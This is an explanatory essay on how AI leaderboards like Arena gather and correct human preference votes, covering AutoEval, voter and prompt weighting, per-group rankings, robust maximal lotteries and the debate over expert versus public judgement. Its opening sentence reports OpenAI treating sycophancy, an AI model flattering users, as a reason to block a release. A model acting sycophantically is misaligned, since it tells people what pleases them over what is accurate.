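OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy and similar faults as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase in which users could give direct feedback. This would give people more time to notice a model's faults. But people who sign up to test unreleased software are likely to be enthusiasts, so the phase could introduce selection bias that the original test mostly avoided.

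### Selecting without new votes

Human votes take days to collect, which limits how many versions a developer can compare. On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, a system that scores a new model before people vote on it.

AutoEval uses a reward model that Arena trained on millions of its visitors' past votes. To score a new AI model, Arena has it answer real prompts from live comparisons that other models have already answered. The reward model estimates how likely the new model is to win each comparison. Arena then treats these probabilities as votes and combines them with human votes on the other models to calculate an ordinary Arena score. This takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" on the leaderboard until enough people have voted.

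To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released afterwards. Its ranking correlated with the ranking from live votes at more than 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. Arena also reports that its reward model for text predicts human votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose AI judges such as GPT-5.

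All of these tests compare AutoEval with the votes of Arena's own visitors, and they show that it imitates those voters well. The better it imitates them, the more closely it reproduces any difference between them and other people. AutoEval's reward model is designed to learn its voters' preferences, whereas general-purpose AI judges can agree more with crowd raters than with experts without being designed to, as in Jha's comparison.

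AutoEval may also learn preferences that the voters no longer have. Arena describes human preferences as "a moving target" and balances recent votes against the much larger number of old ones. If ordinary users have been replacing the early enthusiasts, the older votes will shift AutoEval towards the enthusiasts' preferences. The reward model also gives each answer a single score for all users, although Arena notes that different users value different qualities.

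Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models from a large pool before paying for a full live evaluation. This makes it much cheaper for a developer to choose among many versions of one model. But people would vote only on the versions shortlisted by AutoEval, which models Arena's past voters, so a version that suits a different group of people could be dropped before anyone had seen it.

Cheaper testing may not benefit users much. Suppose that among versions of one model, AutoEval's scores correlate at 0.7 with the pool's real preferences, lower than the 0.98 for models in general because the versions are so alike. Suppose also that the pool's preferences correlate at 0.5 with the users', and that AutoEval's errors are unrelated to what users want. AutoEval's scores then correlate at 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, with the users' preferences. The version AutoEval scores highest out of 1,000 would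 be 3.24 standard deviations above average on AutoEval but only 1.13 above average on the users' preferences. Choosing the best of 27 versions by error-free votes from the same pool would have given the users 1.00. Under these invented but plausible figures, testing 37 times as many versions adds about an eighth to the users' gain.

Developers can also use the same votes to select training data. In an earlier experiment, LMArena had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers used each of nine reward models to choose among the answers, and trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each set of choices. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes to find which reward model had produced the best chatbot. This is a sensible way to check whether real people like a reward model's choices, but the people voting were the site's usual voters.

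In October 2026 Arena reported that it had trained FLUX.2-dev, an openly available image model, on 5 million of its votes combined with explicit written criteria. The model rose to second place on Arena's live image leaderboard. Because the training votes and the judges came from the same site, this is strong evidence that a developer can learn what Arena's voters like, but only weak evidence of how other people would rate the images. The written criteria could limit the voters' influence where the criteria and votes conflict, depending on who wrote the criteria and how much weight they had.

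In February 2026, Arena launched Max, which uses more than 5 million votes to choose the model that should handle each prompt best. In May it became the default for people who chat with a single model on the site. Many of those people never vote, so other people's preferences help determine which model answers them.

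## Weighting votes, separate rankings and the choice of whose judgement counts

After the votes are in, analysts can respond to a skewed pool of raters by giving some votes more weight, ranking the models separately for each group, or looking for a mix of models that serves every group tolerably well. These methods require information about the raters or their prompts, and someone has to decide whose preferences the result should represent.

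### Weighting the voters

Pollsters correct a lopsided sample with post-stratification. They work out the result within each group and then average the groups according to their shares of the target population:

adjusted win rate = sum over groups g of W(g) × p(g)

Here W(g) is the group's share of the target population and p(g) is the win rate among its voters. In the example of a site where 80% of voters but only 10% of users are technical, post-stratification changes model A's win rate from a raw 57% to 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 45% = 46.5%, which puts B first. To make the same correction in a Bradley–Terry fit, an analyst weights each vote by W(g)/s(g), where s(g) is the group's share of the votes. A technical person's vote then has a weight of 0.125 and anyone else's has a weight of 4.5.

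The correction costs precision, because the result now depends mostly on the minority of voters who aren't technical. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish measures the loss:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 10,000 votes, the weights add up to 8,000 × 0.125 + 2,000 × 4.5 = 10,000, and their squares to 8,000 × 0.125² + 2,000 × 4.5² = 40,625. The weighted votes are therefore about as precise as 2,460 unweighted ones, and the margin of error rises from 1 to 2 percentage points. The figure of 2,460 is Kish's effective sample size, which covers only the loss of precision, whereas Meng's also includes the effect of bias. The larger margin of error is worth accepting because the weighting removes a bias of 10.5 points.

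Removing a small bias would not justify losing that much precision. With these shares and 10,000 votes, weighting reduces the typical error only if the bias is more than about 0.9 points. With 500 votes, the bias has to be more than about 4 points. Age and ethnicity predict preferences weakly, so weighting by them can easily add more error from noise than it removes from bias. Correcting a milder skew loses less precision. If 25% of voters and 5% of users were technical, 10,000 weighted votes would be as precise as about 8,200 unweighted ones. Weighting Scale's Showdown voters, of whom 7.4% are 55 or over, to match a population where a third are that old would leave the precision of about half as many votes.

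Post-stratification requires knowing each voter's group and each group's share of the target population. HUMAINE could weight votes to the census because it had asked participants about themselves and aimed to represent the adults of two countries. There is no census of chatbot users, and their make-up changes within a year or two. The number of groups also grows quickly when analysts combine traits. Three age bands, two genders, four levels of education and ten countries make 240 groups, and analysts cannot weight the votes of a group in which nobody has voted.

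A harder problem is that weighting assumes the voters from each group are typical of it. Suppose that non-technical people who never visit voting sites prefer A 53% of the time, while non-technical volunteers prefer it 45% of the time. The users' true win rate for A is then about 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 53% = 53.7%. The raw figure of 57% was 3.3 points too high, but the weighted figure of 46.5% is 7.2 points too low and puts the wrong model ahead. Weighting made the result worse because it gave most of the influence to the non-technical volunteers, who were less typical of their group, and no calculation on the votes alone would reveal the error.

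Weighting did not rescue the Facebook vaccination survey either, although its organisers had adjusted the responses for age and gender.

### Weighting the prompts

The groups in the formula can also be groups of questions. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tests AI models on questions rewritten in different writing styles. Some rewrites fail, and the failure rate depends on the question's difficulty, so the surviving set may contain too many easy questions. The paper groups questions by difficulty, using the average score of all the models, and weights each group by its share of the original set.

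A leaderboard can weight its prompts to match what people ask in everyday use, as Caoui did with the mix of subjects on ChatGPT. This takes much less new information than weighting voters, because a voting site already has the text of every prompt and OpenAI's researchers have published the shares of different subjects on ChatGPT. It also loses little precision. Reducing the share of mathematics and coding prompts from 17% to 5.1% by weighting leaves 10,000 votes with the precision of about 9,100 unweighted votes.

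Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets users pick the kinds of prompt that matter to them, adjust how much each counts and watch the ranking change. Ten practitioners tried it, and the researchers report that it helped them look past the overall ranking, but ten people are too few to show that the tool leads to better choices. A company could at least use such a tool to leave out uninformative prompts. Arena's 2025 data contain over 1,000 bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of them, often between nearly identical replies. Another 205 prompts ask how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a question people use to expose models' mistakes.

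Weighting votes by prompt category corrects the mix of questions but not the mix of voters. After the adjustment, most of the weight might go to votes about recipes and emails, but those votes would still come from people who chose to spend time on a site for comparing AI models. The categories are also broad, so giving coding its correct share doesn't correct for differences among coding prompts. A coding prompt on Arena may be a deliberate challenge, while one on ChatGPT may come from someone who can't get a spreadsheet to add up.

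### Separate rankings

Weighting produces one ranking, so someone has to decide how much each group's votes count. Publishing a separate ranking for each group avoids that decision. A hospital, for example, can consult the ranking for medicine and ignore the rest.

Arena added rankings by occupation when it launched Arena Expert. According to LMArena, Anthropic's models scored on average 22 points higher on expert prompts than on the general ranking, and Google's scored 15 points lower, mainly because Google's small open models did badly. That would be useful to someone buying a model for difficult professional work, but Arena produces these rankings by sorting prompts, not voters.

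Scale Labs can sort by the voter's actual profession, but this changes the questions along with the voters. Among prompts that professionals wrote about their own field, 61.2% of those from medical professionals and 50.7% of those from legal professionals were highly difficult. A model could rise in a ranking for doctors because doctors have different standards or because it answers hard questions better. A hospital may not care which reason applies, but the ranking can't show whether doctors and patients would disagree about the same answer.

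Every split also leaves fewer votes per ranking. Only 5.5% of Arena's prompts count as expert, so a ranking based on them has margins of error about 4.3 times as wide as one based on all the votes. Jung and colleagues sorted the same votes into different numbers of topics, from 100 to 600, and the chance that two models' scores would overlap rose almost in proportion to the number of topics. Researchers often respond by dropping models. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), which estimates how the best choice of model varies with the language and type of prompt, kept only 16 of the 53 models in Arena's data so that enough votes linked each pair. Its results therefore don't show a buyer how any of the other 37 compare.

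HUMAINE compromises by shrinking group scores towards the overall scores. Moondra and colleagues instead look for a small set of rankings that together describe most of the votes. They count a vote as covered by a ranking if the ranking gave the actual outcome a probability close enough to 1. At the same threshold, five rankings together covered over 96% of Arena's votes, while the single global ranking covered 21%.

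The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it. Two rankings in exactly opposite orders, each with wide gaps between the models, would cover every vote that had a winner, even if all the voters had chosen at random. The high coverage therefore can't show that Arena's voters fall into five groups with different tastes. Separate rankings are more useful when readers know which one applies to them, as they do when each ranking is for a particular language or task.

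### Robust lotteries

A service may have to serve all its users with the same few models, whatever the differences between groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, by Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, proposes choosing a mix of models that protects the worst-served group. The method starts from the margin between each pair of models:

M(i, j) = (wins of i over j − wins of j over i) / (all comparisons of i and j that had a winner)

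A margin of 0 is an even split and a margin of 0.6 is a win rate of 80%. A lottery gives each model a probability and draws one at random for each request. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no rival model beats the drawn model more than half the time on average. A maximal lottery always exists. If one model beats every other head to head, it gets all the probability, so a maximal lottery would choose blue instead of red in the three-colour example. Adding a copy of a model doesn't help it, because the model and its copy split the probability the model would have had alone.

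Khalaf and colleagues show the weakness of this method with an invented example of English and Spanish speakers.

| Win rate | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against Model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 against Model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 against Model 3 | 80% | 20% |

English speakers clearly favour Model 1. Spanish speakers have cyclic preferences, favouring 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, so their maximal lottery gives each model a one-third chance. When an analyst pools the votes, the result depends heavily on each group's share. If 51% of voters are English speakers, Model 1 narrowly beats Model 3 and the lottery always picks it. If 49% are, Model 1 narrowly loses to Model 3, and the lottery gives each of the two about a 49.5% chance. A change of two percentage points in who votes would thus give English speakers their least favourite model about half the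 time.

A robust lottery assigns probabilities to the models so that the lowest win rate across all groups and rivals is as high as possible. Here, Model 1 gets a probability of two thirds and Model 2 gets one third. The table shows each choice's lowest win rate against any rival model.

| Choice | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 alone | 50% | 20% |
| Each model a third of the time | 30% | 50% |
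| Model 1 two thirds, Model 2 one third | 40% | 40% |

The mix includes Model 2, even though both groups strongly prefer Model 1 to it, because Model 2 beats Model 3, which Spanish speakers prefer to Model 1. The robust lottery protects people against regretting that they didn't get a particular alternative, but it does not necessarily give them the model they like best. If the service knows which language a person speaks, it can do better by using Model 1 for English speakers and the even mix for Spanish speakers, which guarantees 50% to both groups.

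An analyst can also choose a lottery between the ordinary and the robust one by setting ρ, the share of the total weight that may move between groups. At ρ = 0 the groups keep their observed shares, and at ρ = 1 the worst-served group can have all the weight. Khalaf and colleagues derive a value of ρ that allows for chance variation in the observed shares, which is about 0.025 for their Arena data at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes that the voters are a random sample of the target population. For self-selected voters, the right value depends on how much their mix of groups might differ from that of the users, which nobody knows.

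Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models: 26,172 in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. As ρ increased, the win rate on held-back votes rose for the worst-served language and fell modestly for the best-served one. The guaranteed win rate can never exceed 50%, since any mix of models ties with itself. The robust lottery also fitted chance patterns less. Its win rates on the votes used to build it and on the held-back votes differed by about 2 percentage points, compared with 6 for the ordinary lottery.

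The held-back votes are good evidence that the languages really differ. The paper's examples of pairs that different languages rank in opposite orders are much weaker evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Claude Opus 4 in Chinese (5 votes), Polish (17) and Russian (10) but lost in English (54). If two models were evenly matched in every language, English would still favour a different model from the other three languages about one time in eight, so chance could produce some of these reversals among the 253 possible pairs of 23 models. The make-up of the mix is also uncertain, because repeating the calculation on resampled votes gave some of the probability to OpenAI's o3 as well.

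Protecting the worst-served group gives the smallest and noisiest groups a lot of influence. The 2,565 Chinese votes can change the mix as much as ten times that number of English votes. Giving them that influence is a choice about fairness, which the analyst can't justify from the votes. The method also protects only the groups that the analyst has defined, so a mix that serves all four language groups well could still serve pensioners badly.

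A company that can route requests to several models can use the mix directly. It can also add a limit on cost, which matters because Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens and DeepSeek R1 cost $0.28. But users might dislike getting a different model from one request to the next. A school that must sign a contract for one model can't use a lottery, but it could treat the mix as a shortlist and try each model with its own pupils. Choosing the single model with the best worst case may not help, because in the English and Spanish example all three models have a worst case of 20%. The school would have to decide which group matters more, or how to average them, which is the choice of weights the method was meant to avoid.

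### Keeping each rater's labels

All of these corrections depend on information that vote collectors have to record at the time. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey and points out that a narrow or undisclosed choice of raters can amplify bias in the models trained on it. Recording who the raters are lets researchers balance assignments during collection and post-stratify afterwards, possibly for a target population chosen later.

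Keeping a code for each rater is useful even without personal details. Suppose one enthusiast casts 60 votes, all for model A, and 40 other people cast one vote each, 15 for A and 25 for B. A wins 75% of the votes, but if each person counts equally, its share is 16/41, or 39%. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) makes this correction by dividing each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons they supplied. Sortition means choosing people by lot, as courts do for juries. In one version, the researchers draw a panel of raters by lot to represent the public and train only on the panel's votes. In the other, they keep everyone's votes and weight each rater by the chance of being picked. The second version wastes less data, but a few raters with very large weights can make the result unstable, so the researchers also consider capping the weights.

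Counting people equally doesn't always change the result much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averaged one of its measures two ways, over comparisons and over annotators, and the results differed by less than one point in every category. Checking whether the weighting matters requires the individual labels.

Individual labels also show how people disagree. The MultiPref dataset keeps each rater's verdict, not just the majority's choice, so other researchers could still calculate how often two crowd workers disagree, the figure missing from Jha's comparison. Moondra and colleagues had no voter codes for the Arena data, so they had to treat each vote as coming from a separate user.

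The main objection is privacy, because a rare combination of traits can identify a person. Publishing broad age bands and withholding rare combinations reduces that risk. A site that doesn't want to publish anything about individuals could still report how it recruited its raters, whether it paid or screened them, how many people voted and how the votes were spread among them.

### The dispute over the target

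Better data would not settle whose preferences a ranking should follow. Some companies want experts to decide, Arena defends the judgement of anyone who chooses to vote, and others want a sample of the people AI affects.

Surge AI, which sells expert ratings to developers, compares Arena to a medical system that picks doctors by asking internet users to vote after listening for two seconds. The comparison is unfair to voters who read carefully, but it rests on a good argument that adding voters doesn't help when most of them miss the same error. Suppose a fifth of raters notice that an answer recommends a dangerous dose and reject it, while 65% of the others prefer it because it reads well. The answer wins with 52% of the vote (0.8 × 65%), and a million votes would only make that win more certain. LMSYS attributed most of the gap between Arena's crowd and its graduate students to mistakes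 and overlooked factual errors.

Arena's defenders can reply that voters often notice which answer is right, as they did in most of the mathematics problems with only one right answer. Experts are also hard to recruit. ZDNet Korea reports that Ion Stoica, one of Arena's founders, asked experts to evaluate models and that nearly all declined for lack of time. Companies such as Surge now pay experts to do this work, but collections of expert votes such as MedArena's are still tiny compared with Arena's. Experts also disagree with one another on matters of taste, as the programmers did about comments in code.

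Angelopoulos, another of the founders, said that the world is turning against experts as the final judges of everything, and that people can have valuable opinions without a doctorate, according to ZDNet Korea. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a podcast from the investment firm a16z, which has invested in Arena, discusses why tests judged only by experts are no longer enough. The strongest reason is that the person who typed a request knows better than any specialist what they wanted. For example, someone asking for help with a wedding speech is the best judge of whether the result sounds like them.

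This is a strong case for letting ordinary people vote, but it doesn't show that Arena's volunteers are representative of ordinary people. It leaves open what people who never visit the site would choose. Hind (2025) adds in *Gaming the Arena* that a desire to capture attention drives the growth of such sites, because a high rank helps developers sell their products. In May 2025, for example, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader on LMArena, according to ZDNet Korea. Such publicity gives developers a reason to please these particular voters, though it doesn't make the votes wrong.

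The case for sampling the public is that it reaches people whom volunteer and expert samples both leave out. A chatbot's manner, and what it will say about religion or abortion, affects people who have no interest in comparing models, and the only way to learn their views is to ask them. PRISM's all-white panels served everyone else worse, and a voting site that attracts mostly one kind of person could do the same without its operators knowing.

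A public sample has its own weaknesses. It costs much more per vote, and its members may have to judge tasks they never do. They are no better than volunteers at spotting a wrong dose. Most of HUMAINE's judgements about trust and safety were ties, so it can be hard to separate models with a public sample on the questions where the public has the strongest claim to be heard. It is also unclear who should be in the sample, since a doctor's chatbot affects patients who never use it. Equal votes also let a majority outvote the minority with the most at stake, such as the students who need the Pell Grant.

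### Dividing the work by kind of question

Mercor, which also sells expert evaluation, says that Arena's votes measure what people prefer, while Mercor's own tests, which experts grade against set criteria, measure whether a model has done a professional task correctly. This division of labour suits Mercor's business, but it is sensible and can extend to the public as well.

| Question | Whose judgement | Main difficulty |
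|---|---|---|
| Is the dose, tax figure or legal reference right? | Experts, or a test with known answers | Experts are scarce and sometimes disagree |
| Is the answer clear, and is its tone and length right? | The people who will use the product | Volunteers may not resemble them |
| How should a chatbot handle disputed moral or political subjects? | A sample of the people affected | Someone must decide who is affected and how to treat minorities |
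| Does using the model do people good over months? | People followed over time, with outcomes measured | One quick vote, by anyone, records almost none of this |

An ordinary comparison vote combines judgements of correctness and preference, since a person picks one whole answer over another. Evaluators could separate the two by having experts remove the wrong answers and then letting users choose among the rest. Users would often still have a choice, since both answers were right in most of the Arena mathematics problems that Jung and colleagues checked.

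The separation works less well where correctness and manner overlap. For example, a panel of psychiatrists that removed "wrong" answers about therapy would partly be imposing its own school of thought. Someone also has to decide how much clarity to give up for accuracy, since laypeople can find the more accurate answer harder to understand, as they did with ChatGPT's answers in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. A patient who misreads the more accurate answer may still take the wrong dose, and physicians who score only accuracy would not detect that problem.
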